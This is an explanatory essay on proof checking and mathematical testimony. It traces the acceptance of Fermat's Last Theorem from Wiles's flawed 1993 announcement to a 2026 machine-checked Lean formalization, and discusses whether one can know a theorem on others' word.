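# Whether a mathematical proof must be checked by experts, and how most people rely on testimony for results like Fermat's Last Theorem

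## Proof, checking and acceptance: the basic terms

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows, by logic alone, from axioms (the assumptions that mathematicians agree to start from) and results already proved. Proofs range from a paragraph to hundreds of pages, and the long ones draw on the work of generations. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of it ran to 129 pages and, according to the AI company Anthropic, took months to verify. Few people have followed the proof, and nearly everyone who believes the theorem, including most mathematicians, believes it because others say the proof is right.

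Whether a proof is correct does not depend on who has read it. Mathematicians accept a result when they treat it as proved and build on it, and for long proofs that has nearly always rested on a few qualified readers. Since 2026 it has sometimes rested on machine checking. In November of that year, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, long the best-known open problem in mathematics, one day after the proof's release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

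### Truth, proof, acceptance and knowledge

Discussions of the question often run together four claims about a theorem:

- the statement is true;
- a correct proof of it exists, in the sense that somebody has written one;
- the mathematical community accepts the proof;
- a given person knows the result.

A true mathematical statement may not have a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a mechanical procedure can list will prove every truth about the whole numbers. More often, a proof exists but nobody has found it yet. Bernhard Riemann stated his mapping theorem, a basic result about functions of complex numbers, in his doctoral thesis of 1851, but his proof relied on assumptions that fail in some cases. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) dates the first correct proof to 1912, 61 years later.

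A case from number theory shows more fully that the four claims are distinct. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a result about the gaps between neighbouring primes (a prime is a whole number above 1 divisible only by 1 and itself). They claimed that, for any fraction of the average gap, however small, infinitely many gaps are smaller than that fraction. Granville (2023), who was involved, describes what followed in *Accepted proofs*. The manuscript gave the new part of the argument in full but only sketched some of the technical lemmas, which are auxiliary results used in the main proof. Those lemmas resembled statements already in the literature, so specialists believed them, and prominent mathematicians praised the breakthrough to the press. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then pushed the method further and found, to their surprise, that it gave infinitely many pairs of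 primes at most 16 apart, which is nearly the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs differ by 2). This looked too good to be true, so they traced their steps back to one lemma and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version of the proof with János Pintz.

In 2003 the statement was true and much of the community accepted the proof, but the proof was wrong. A number theorist who believed the result that year had a true belief, but it seems odd to say she knew it, since the argument she relied on did not work.

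Other accepted proofs were not saved in this way. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss, then a young mathematician, published work in topology in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. An error in Proposition 4.5 invalidated the main result. According to Granville, Nikolai Mnev, a mathematician in St Petersburg, found the mistakes and told Biss and other experts privately, then waited four years before making them public. *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) names Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, among the leading mathematicians whose mistaken work the community also accepted for a while.

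A proof can also be correct before mathematicians accept its result as a theorem. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then 57 and unknown, claimed a major advance on prime gaps. Experts at first hesitated to read such a difficult manuscript from a stranger, but once they began, they quickly recognized the advance.

### Three readings of the question

The question "Must experts check a proof?" can be about how acceptance works in practice, how it ought to work, or whether expert agreement is part of what makes an argument a proof. People who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions.

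In practice, experts usually have to check a proof before mathematicians accept it. The exceptions are proofs short enough to need no specialist and, recently, proofs that machines have checked. *On Mathematical Ways of Knowing* (2019) reports that most mathematicians consider belief in a statement justified once it has a proof that experts can agree on. David Hume described something similar in 1739, in a passage that Granville quotes: a mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over his proof, more confident still when his friends approve, and most confident when the learned world accepts it.

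Whether acceptance *should* work this way is harder to settle. Granville favors experts because they have seen many similar arguments, so they can tell the standard parts from the new ones and spend their effort where a mistake is likely. A newcomer must check everything and has little idea where to look hardest. But relying on the experts' instinct let the false lemma through in 2003. Pelc points out that young students often find mistakes their seniors have missed, because a student who is sure of nothing goes through every step. This seems to be a reason to add other kinds of checking to the experts' reading, but little reason to drop that reading.

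The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whom Granville also quotes, writes that people generally understand a proof to be "an argument compelling consensus". *On Mathematical Ways of Knowing* goes further, holding that an argument remains an *alleged* proof until experts judge it valid, even though their judgment doesn't change the text. Making agreement part of the definition misclassifies cases like that of Goldston and Yıldırım. If acceptance made an argument a proof, their first manuscript would have been a proof until the counterexample was found, but mathematicians say it never was one.

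A weaker condition avoids this objection. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, cite the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's idea of transferability, which requires that a relevant expert be able to become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. A proof that nobody has read can meet this condition, because the condition concerns what the text would do for a competent reader. The community still matters, because its standards of rigour, which change over time, help determine who counts as competent and how much detail such a reader needs.

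### A proof that any patient reader can check

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a simple example of a transferable proof. Let n be the product of all the primes in any finite list, plus 1. Some prime p divides n. If p were on the list, it would also divide the product, and therefore the difference between n and the product, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is not on the list. Since the list was arbitrary, no finite list contains all the primes.

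In the translation that Clark University publishes, Euclid argues with three primes, A, B and C, and leaves the reader to see that the same argument works for any finite list of primes. Multiplying 2, 3 and 5 and adding 1 gives 31, which is prime. Doing the same with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,031, which is not prime, according to a University of Cambridge note on the proof, because it equals 59 × 509. The argument still holds, because 59 and 509 are both primes missing from the list.

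Euclid relies on one earlier result, that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. A reader who doubts this can check it by taking the number's smallest divisor greater than 1. If that divisor were not prime, it would have a smaller divisor greater than 1, which would also divide the original number, contradicting the choice of the smallest. A reader who has checked this result doesn't have to take any part of the proof on someone else's word.

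A proof that runs to hundreds of pages has the same logic but can no longer be read this way. Granville describes refereeing a 104-page paper for a top journal. The paper built on several hundred further pages, all from the previous five years. Although he is an expert in the field and trusted the authors' technique enough not to check every detail, the job took him weeks. An outsider would first have to master the recent literature, and would become something of an expert in the process.

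Those several hundred pages cite others, so the full argument behind a modern theorem can easily reach thousands of pages, and hardly anyone reads back that far. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), recalls learning as a graduate student that in any field, an author may cite a generally known and accepted theorem without having read the full paper. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the resulting problem that no researcher can personally verify every result. Citation also introduces errors. In Granville's example, an author states an assumption once, near the start of a paper, and intends it to hold throughout. A later author quotes one of the theorems word for word, misses the assumption, and applies the theorem where it does not hold.

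How easily someone can read a proof depends heavily on their training. Thurston notes that specialists can often explain the proof of a significant new theorem to a colleague in the same subfield in minutes, and that the colleague can understand the written paper in hours or days. Mathematicians from a neighbouring subfield may not know the basic concepts.

### Informal proofs, gaps, referees and preprints

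Euclid's argument and Wiles's are both informal proofs. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical language that leaves out routine steps and is meant to convince trained readers. Such a proof can still be careful, and nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal.

A gap is a step that a proof does not justify. Some gaps are routine to fill, like the existence of a prime divisor in Euclid's proof. Others are hard to fill, and some are impossible, as with the 2003 lemma, which was false. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, in a passage that Pelc discusses, describes a reader who cannot see why B follows from A and works out intermediate claims that lead from one to the other. A student may then need further claims in between, and Rav sees no fixed point at which the process must stop. How much detail is enough depends on the reader, which is one reason two competent people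 can disagree about whether a proof has a gap that matters.

A referee is an expert, usually anonymous, whom a journal's editor asks to judge whether a submitted paper is correct, new and interesting enough to publish. Referees should make a serious effort to verify the details, but Granville writes that, by general agreement, the author remains responsible for correctness.

A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before a journal has reviewed it, or without any review. Anyone can post one, and the label doesn't indicate whether the proof works. *A rigorous proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Abe, 2025) had reached version 19 by late November 2025, with a notice from Cambridge University Press that it had not peer-reviewed the content at the time of posting.

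### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

A formal proof is a proof that states every step in an exact logical language. Pelc calls it a "derivation" and gives the standard definition, a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One such rule is *modus ponens*, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Because the rules are fixed, checking a formal proof requires no understanding of its subject, and a machine can do it.

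People could in principle write and check formal proofs by hand, but Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are far too many steps to do this in practice. Mathematicians therefore use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its users share a library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can cite.

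The kernel of a proof assistant decides whether each step of a proof is valid. Developers keep it small so that people can inspect it closely. Mistakes elsewhere in the software do not let a false proof through, but the kernel can have bugs of its own. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends also exporting proofs and running them through several independent checkers, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

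A single inference shows how far apart the two styles are. In Euclid's proof a mathematician writes "some prime p divides n" and moves on. The Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) set the proof beside a Lean version. With its labels shortened, the same step reads:

```
obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd⟩ := Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd hn
```

The long name in the middle refers to a Mathlib theorem: every natural number other than 1 has a prime divisor. Lean will not apply it without a proof that n is not 1. The last name on the line, `hn`, stands for that proof, which the author has to supply:

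1. n is the product of the listed primes plus 1, so n differs from 1 exactly when the product differs from 0.
2. A product differs from 0 exactly when none of its factors is 0.
3. Every factor is prime, and 0 is not prime.

Hardly any human reader would ask for this, but the exercise shows that the proof uses the primality of the listed numbers nowhere else, which is easy to miss on paper. Formal proofs can also be short. Mathlib's proof of Euclid's theorem, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* reproduces, takes about ten lines because it cites results already in the library.

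Many philosophers hold what Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, that an informal proof is correct only if, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal one. Pelc objected that for deep theorems this link between informal and formal proof gives no reason for confidence. He argued that nobody had justified any upper limit on the length of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it might be too long for a computer the size of the universe to check. The objection was fair in 2014, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, so the objection now holds at most for theorems that nobody has yet formalized.

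Weatherall and Wolfson's own criticism, which does not depend on length, is that the match between formal systems and informal proofs does not explain why informal proofs are valuable. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments mathematicians already found convincing, so the match shows that the logicians did their job well. They grant, however, that correct informal proofs can generally be made formal, which is what matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is right.

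A kernel checks whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, has a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be harder to notice, because a valid proof could then pass the kernel without proving Fermat's theorem.

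## Fermat's Last Theorem: how a proof few could follow was accepted

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, adding that he had a marvellous proof too long to fit there. Nobody has found that proof, and mathematicians now think he was mistaken. When a German prize for a solution opened in 1908, 621 wrong attempts appeared in the first year, according to Anthropic.

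### The argument in outline

Proving the theorem only requires ruling out solutions when n is 4 or an odd prime p. Every n above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, and if n = pk then aⁿ = (aᵏ)ᵖ, so a solution for n would give one for p. Fermat proved the case n = 4. By 1993, calculations had ruled out solutions for every exponent from 3 to four million, as Rubin and Silverberg note in *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*, an account for non-specialists.

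Wiles's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p greater than 3, and write down the equation

y² = x(x + aᵖ)(x − bᵖ).

This is an elliptic curve, which here means an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic in x with no repeated roots. The cubic's roots are 0, −aᵖ and bᵖ. The distances between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ, so all three are pth powers. In 1985 Gerhard Frey stated in a lecture that a curve this unusual could not be modular, and mathematicians now call it the Frey curve.

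A curve is modular if a certain kind of highly symmetric function, a modular form, predicts how many solutions the curve's equation has in remainder arithmetic. Rubin and Silverberg's example of a modular curve is y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16), and part of the claim can be checked by hand. Let x and y run from 0 to 10, and count the pairs for which the two sides leave the same remainder on division by 11. There are 15. Mathematicians add one more point "at infinity", which makes 16, and subtract the total from 11 + 1 to get −4. The same count with 7 in place of 11 gives 0. Now multiply out the infinite product

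t · (1 − tⁿ)(1 − t³ⁿ)(1 − t⁵ⁿ)(1 − t¹⁵ⁿ), with the four brackets repeated for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The coefficient of t¹¹ is −4 and the coefficient of t⁷ is 0. The product is a modular form, and the agreement continues for all but finitely many primes.

In the 1950s and 1960s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Ken Ribet then proved that Frey was right, following ideas of Jean-Pierre Serre. Each modular form has a level, a whole number that specifies its symmetries (15 in the example). Ribet showed that if the Frey curve were modular, there would also have to be a level 2 form of a type that does not exist at that level. Proving that curves like Frey's *are* modular would therefore be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

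Wiles did this for the semistable curves, a large class that includes the ones he needed. He didn't match each curve to a modular form directly. The points of an elliptic curve can be added together, and nine of them give zero when added to themselves three times. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle those nine points in a pattern, the curve's "mod 3 representation". His argument then runs roughly as follows:

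1. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell implies that the mod 3 pattern comes from a modular form, provided the pattern is not too simple (in the technical term, provided it is irreducible).
2. A "lifting" argument shows that if the pattern comes from a modular form, so does the whole curve.
3. If the mod 3 pattern is too simple, use the corresponding pattern for 5. Wiles found a second curve with the same mod 5 pattern but a usable mod 3 pattern. Steps 1 and 2 show that the second curve is modular. The mod 5 pattern that the two curves share therefore comes from a modular form, and lifting from 5 shows that the first curve is modular too.

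Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Modular forms supply some of the ways a mod 3 pattern can extend to a full one, and Wiles had to show that there are no others of the relevant type. For this he needed an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and his proof of that bound failed.

### What the press reported in June 1993, and what anyone had checked

Wiles announced the proof in three lectures at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on 21, 22 and 23 June 1993. Their title, "Modular forms, elliptic curves, and Galois representations", did not mention Fermat. Rumours spread during the week, and the audience of specialists grew from about 40 to about 60. He finished the argument twenty minutes into the third talk and added that it implied Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Nautilus' *How Math’s Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015).

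Kevin Buzzard, now a number theorist at Imperial College London, attended the first lecture as a second-year graduate student. He recalls in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he found it "completely incomprehensible". He skipped the other two lectures and went on holiday to Ireland. When he came back to Cambridge a week later, he heard that the theorem had been proved. So even a student who had attended one of the lectures, and had more relevant training than almost anyone who read the newspapers, learned of the result from other people.

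Newspapers had reported the announcement by the next morning. The New York Times headline of 24 June, listed in *The Saga of Andrew Wiles 1988-1995*, was "At Last, Shout of 'Eureka!' in Age-Old Math Mystery". The Independent remarked that the theorem should have been called a conjecture "until last Wednesday", the day of the third lecture. Time reported that Wiles had unravelled the greatest unsolved mystery of mathematics. The Associated Press' *Longtime Math Mystery Reported Solved* was the most carefully worded. It reported that Wiles "claims to have solved" the problem and that experts would spend days looking for flaws, though the checking took months.

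At that point refereeing had not begun, and the manuscript of about 200 pages was not public. The specialists in Cambridge had heard three lectures, which was enough to judge whether the strategy was sensible and fitted what they already knew, but not to check the details. When Ribet vouched for the result in Time, he cited Wiles's reputation as a careful and methodical mathematician. That was a good reason to take the claim seriously, but a much weaker reason to think that every step was right. Many newspapers worked from faxes from the Newton Institute and Princeton, so their readers were relying on journalists, who relied on press releases based on the word of people who had heard the talks.

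There was also a recent reason for caution. In 1988, reports had circulated for a few weeks that Yoichi Miyaoka had proved the theorem, until experts found his argument lacking, as the Los Angeles Times' *Not Proved* recorded.

### The gap and the way round it

Wiles submitted the manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, and the editor divided it among six referees, including Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton. According to Nautilus, Katz and the French mathematician Luc Illusie went through the logic of their part for two months. During this work, Katz asked Wiles a question that Wiles could not answer satisfactorily. Wiles had tried to bound the size of the Selmer group with an Euler system, a family of linked algebraic objects, but his construction of the system did not work as he had described it.

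For some months only a small circle knew this. In an early November 1993 draft of their report, *Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Rubin and Silverberg still presented Wiles's result as enough to prove the theorem, and mentioned only that referees were checking the proof. In early December Wiles posted a public statement that the calculation of the bound was "not yet complete as it stands", though he expected to finish it soon. Rubin and Silverberg added the news just before their paper went to press. Newspaper readers learned of it from articles like the Associated Press's *Solver of Fermat’s Last Theorem Comes Up Shy, But That Figures* (12 December 1993), almost six months after Wiles announced the proof.

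Rubin and Silverberg point out that some of Wiles's theorems did not depend on the missing bound. These theorems already gave the first infinite family of essentially different modular elliptic curves. But the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did depend on the bound. Like Goldston and Yıldırım's result on prime gaps ten years later, the theorem was true, but its announced proof did not work.

Wiles spent about a year on the repair, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, his former student. In June 1994 the New York Times ran the headline "A Year Later, Snag Persists In Math Proof". Wiles was close to giving up when, that September, he saw that an approach he had dropped earlier would work. He and Taylor proved that certain Hecke algebras (rings built from natural operations on modular forms) are complete intersections, which roughly means that defining them takes no more equations than their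 dimension requires. The bound followed from this.

Faltings (1995) explains in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that Taylor and Wiles's paper circumvents the gap instead of closing it. Nobody had to make the original Euler system work. In October 1994 two manuscripts went out, a long one by Wiles and a short one by Taylor and Wiles that supplied the crucial step. The *Annals of Mathematics* published both in May 1995, at 109 and 20 pages, which add up to the usual figure of 129.

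The New York Times was more careful this time. Its article of 31 January 1995, excerpted in *NYT on Fermat Proof* (1995), attributed the news that the theorem had been solved to "those who have read" the revised, still unpublished proof. The witnesses in June 1993 had mostly only heard about a proof. Earlier referees had also already searched the text for errors, apart from the new step, which was short.

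### How many people have read the whole proof

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have followed the whole proof. The number would also depend on what "the whole proof" means, since the 129 pages rest on a great deal of earlier work.

Probably hundreds of people have followed the proof in detail, either in the two 1995 papers or in a textbook version. This is a guess, but some evidence supports it. Several leading number theorists began extending the method within months, and by 1999 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor had used it to prove the full conjecture that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular. It would be hard to extend the method without understanding it in detail. Henri Darmon, Diamond and Taylor also wrote a 154-page exposition, and universities have taught graduate courses on the proof.

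The number theorist Michael Harris gives a more specific case in *Why the Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem Doesn’t Need to Be Enhanced* (Quanta Magazine, 2019). In the autumn of 2016, ten mathematicians met in Princeton and proved a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms in a new setting. All ten understood the structure of Wiles's proof, and each had come to understand it by a different route. Harris expects that if they had been asked to write the proof out as a sequence of deductions, they would have produced ten different versions, each leaving out some details, and that each mathematician would have called their own version Wiles's proof.

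Perhaps no one has also checked everything the papers cite. In a 2019 talk quoted in The Day, Buzzard said, "I believe that no human, alive or dead, knows all the details". The amount of reading alone makes this plausible. Barry Mazur's 1977 paper on modular curves, which the argument needs to show that the Frey curve's mod p pattern is irreducible, is 154 pages long. Ribet's paper is 46 pages, Tunnell's is 3, and Langlands's contribution is a book. All of these cite further work, and Buzzard puts the literature behind the proof at thousands of pages. Much of it had no connection with Fermat when it was written. McLarty observes that Mazur, for example, was not aiming at the theorem as such.

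These two estimates help to explain a disagreement over how well established the theorem was before 2026. Harris argued that number theorists had no use for a formal check, because they saw Wiles's paper as the start of a continuing discussion and a published proof was never supposed to be a self-contained object to be certified and filed away. His ten mathematicians are good evidence that the central argument works, since a fatal error in it would have had to survive ten separate reconstructions. They are weaker evidence about the background literature, because all ten would presumably cite the same theorems of Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell, and an error there could pass into every version. Buzzard worried about that background literature, though he thought the danger small. He still puts his confidence in the proof at 99.9%, and reports that most number theorists would say 100%.

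### The formal proof of 2026

In 2024 Buzzard began a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem in Lean, with £1 million of public money over five years. The eventual aim is a complete formal proof, but the target for the funded period is to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which will be assumed for now. The project follows a modern variant of the proof, along a route largely planned by Taylor, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

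Anthropic formalized the proof first. Its AI agents, all running a version of its model Claude, started in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and finished on the evening of 17 August. The company's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511, along with some 533,000 small supporting lemmas. The code runs to 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. By comparison, a community of volunteers took about eighteen months to formalize a single theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze, according to *Prove2Me* (2026).

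*Prove2Me* describes the platform the agents worked on, which holds a tree of theorem statements with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. An agent proves a statement by assuming the ones directly below it, and other agents then prove those, until everything rests on Mathlib. People on the team wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Otherwise they occasionally set priorities ("push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon") and offered encouragement. The agents also reused 106 files from the Imperial project and an earlier formalization.

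Before work on a statement began, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent reviewed and approved a lemma, but another found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Such mistakes slowed the work but could not make the final theorem false, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma. In the refereeing of 1993, by contrast, a false step that the reader missed would have stayed in the paper.

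The agents followed the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, rather than formalizing the 1995 papers line by line or the modern proof that Buzzard is working on. They proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem requires. By Buzzard's account, the resulting argument works only for primes p of 17 and above, because Mazur's part of it needs the fraction (p − 1)/12, in lowest terms, to have a numerator greater than 1. The fraction is 1/3 for p = 5, 1/2 for 7 and 1 for 13, so the method fails for those primes. It works for 11, where the fraction is 5/6, and for every prime from 17 upwards.

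The small cases came from Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century proof of the theorem for the "regular" primes, those for which a particular failure of unique factorization does not block the proof. The smallest odd prime that is not regular is 37, so Kummer's result covers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck, Riccardo Brasca, Eric Rodriguez and other contributors had already formalized it in Lean.

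### Who checked the formal proof, and how

The platform had compiled each piece separately when it marked the theorem as proved. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later they built the whole tree as one project. They set the build to fail if any step was missing or if the theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib also depends on. The first states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, the second is a version of the axiom of choice, and the third concerns grouping equivalent objects into one.

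The team then ran two outside tools. Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in a short reference file, and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written kernel that was modified slightly to run faster, also accepted the proof. The second kernel was a sensible precaution, because Lean had a bug through which a few lines of code could make it accept a fake proof of this very theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described the bug in September 2026, and the Lean developers have since fixed it.

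Buzzard also checked the proof himself. He compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and it passed. Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores that Anthropic lent him. Anyone with such a machine could have repeated the check, but few people own one. Buzzard had to read only the short statement that the code proves, not the code itself. In 1993, by contrast, Katz had to understand his part of the argument to find the flaw in it.

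He nearly missed the news a second time. Anthropic's first email reached him while he was at a music festival in Wales with the same girlfriend. He didn't recognize the sender, assumed the message was from a crank, and came back to it a week later.

### How much the formal proof added

The formal check added very little to the case for the theorem itself. Someone already 99.9% confident in the theorem could gain at most a tenth of a percentage point. Buzzard writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because as far as he can tell it faithfully follows the early literature. A formal check would have been far more useful in June 1993, had one been possible. Anyone trying to formalize Wiles's manuscript then would have got stuck at the Selmer group bound, because his argument for it did not work.

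The formal proof deals with the worry about the background literature for Fermat's theorem, because everything it needs from papers by Mazur and Langlands is proved in the code rather than taken on trust. It doesn't show that those papers are correct throughout. The agents proved restricted versions of the famous theorems, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general results. The formal proof would not reveal a mistake elsewhere in one of those papers, or one that the agents worked around without saying so.

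Harris also mentioned a concern that some steps in Wiles's proof appear to disregard ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. McLarty (2010), in *What Does it Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, examined which set-theoretic assumptions the published proof uses and whether weaker ones might be enough. The Lean proof does not settle this by itself, because Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC.

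It also does not help anyone understand the theorem. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. According to the documentation, the code "has not been refereed as mathematics". Buzzard's project continues partly for this reason. He has promised his funders additions to Mathlib and an interactive document for exploring the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will make such a document.

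Checking did come to require less effort. AI agents formalized thousands of pages of difficult literature in eleven days, which researchers had not expected in the foreseeable future, as Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Buzzard expects the same methods to extend to results he is less confident about than he was about Fermat. Some papers in his field assume facts that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down in full, and formalizing those papers would show exactly what they take for granted.

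## Whether you can know a theorem because others say it is proved

Consider a reader who has heard that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem but has never looked at the proof. She believes the theorem, and she is right. A sceptic can still argue that she doesn't know it:

1. Nobody knows a theorem without grasping a proof of it.
2. Hearing that someone has proved a theorem does not give the hearer a grasp of the proof.
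3. So the reader does not know Fermat's Last Theorem.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The premise that hearing about a proof falls short of grasping it is hard to dispute. A friend could outline the proof, with the Frey curve and the contradiction, but would leave out the Selmer group bound, which is where the 1993 proof failed. The argument therefore depends on whether knowing a theorem requires grasping a proof.

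This requirement has some support. Mathematicians did not say they knew the theorem when calculations had covered every exponent up to four million, although in most sciences so many tests without a failure would be enough. But this only suggests that *somebody* had to find a proof before anyone could know the theorem. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that each person who knows it must grasp a proof herself.

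### What the requirement would cost

Nobody could meet the requirement if it meant proving every mathematical claim they know. Longworth (2015) points out in *In the Margins* that every proof starts from axioms, so mathematicians must know some things without proving them. Longworth also finds a weaker requirement implausible, under which the sceptic asks for a proof only where one exists. People know that 2 + 2 = 4 before they see its proof, and they are surer of it than of the axioms behind it.

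The requirement also implies that mathematicians do not know most of the results they use. They routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have not read, and sometimes they have little choice. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem by Frederick Almgren, whose preprint is 1,728 pages long. Hales asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite it, and wrote that he would be very fortunate to work through the proof in a year. On the sceptic's view, a mathematician who cites Almgren's theorem without working through the proof does not know the theorem or anything she derives from it.

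Wiles's proof raises the same problem. If grasping it includes grasping the theorems of Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell that it cites, and everything those depend on, then Kevin Buzzard is probably right that nobody has ever grasped it. By the sceptic's standard, nobody would then know Fermat's Last Theorem. The sceptic could reply that a reader may take the cited theorems as given. But that reader relies on other people's word for part of the proof, and the sceptic has to explain why this is acceptable for a large part of a proof but not for the whole.

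A stricter version of the requirement is that knowing a theorem requires a formal proof. Wilhelmus, in *Formalizability and Knowledge Ascriptions in Mathematical Practice*, cites Benedikt Löwe and Thomas Müller's point that mathematicians would then know almost no nontrivial mathematics. In 2006 she ran an online survey on when mathematicians say that someone knows a result, and received 76 valid responses from people who taught or researched mathematics. The results suggest that mathematicians do not necessarily apply standards of this kind. However, the sample was small and recruited through internet newsgroups, and a survey of how people use the word "know" cannot settle what knowledge is.

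A sceptic can consistently accept all of this and still say that mathematicians have well-supported beliefs instead of knowledge. But this view puts Almgren's theorem, for nearly everyone who uses it, in the same class as a plausible conjecture, and mathematicians care a great deal about the difference between a theorem and a conjecture.

### Limiting the doubt to mathematics

Few philosophers think that testimony (someone's word, taken as a reason to believe what they say) never gives knowledge. If it never did, Longworth notes, we would know nothing about Fermat. A more moderate sceptic holds that we can learn from others the date Wiles published his proof, but not that the theorem is true. Longworth considers this view more reasonable and names Immanuel Kant and Bernard Williams among its adherents. Its supporters might argue that mathematical knowledge is a priori (it does not rest on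 experience), or that reason gives everyone equal access to mathematics, so nobody has to defer to an expert.

Longworth challenges this sceptic to say exactly where the doubt stops, and why testimony fails in every case on one side of the line and in none on the other. This is difficult. If a reader knows from others that Wiles proved the theorem, she can infer in one step that it is true, because nobody can prove a false statement. To block the inference, the sceptic has to say that the reader knows only that Wiles published an argument which experts accept. Someone who looks up the number of primes below one million (78,498) also seems to know it just as well as she knows the population of a city she has looked up. The sceptic would have to treat the two differently, although both figures come from other people's counting.

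The idea that mathematics is equally open to everyone fits Euclid's proof about primes much better than Wiles's. Most people would need years of training to follow Wiles's proof, and some could not follow it even then.

### Fermat's word and the newspapers' word

Even if testimony can give mathematical knowledge, not all testimony does. Longworth tests this by asking whether anyone before 1995 could have learned the theorem from Fermat's note in the margin.

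Fermat was an excellent mathematician, but he made mistakes. In 1640 he wrote that he was nearly convinced that every number in the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537, 4,294,967,297, … is prime (each is 1 more than 2 raised to a power of 2). He later claimed to have a proof, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that 641 divides the sixth number. People can still learn from someone who makes mistakes, so the more serious problem is that Fermat probably had no proof of his Last Theorem either. He later challenged others to prove the cases n = 3 and n = 4 but didn't repeat the general claim anywhere else in his papers, which suggests that he had lost confidence in it.

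Longworth still doesn't find the case against Fermat conclusive. Fermat might have known the theorem by intuition, as mathematicians arguably know some axioms. A speaker also may not have to know what he passes on. Longworth describes an intuitionist, a mathematician who rejects some standard forms of reasoning. The intuitionist has read a sound proof that uses them, but she doesn't believe its conclusion, so she doesn't know it. She is still willing to report it to others, and many philosophers would say her listeners can learn the theorem from her.

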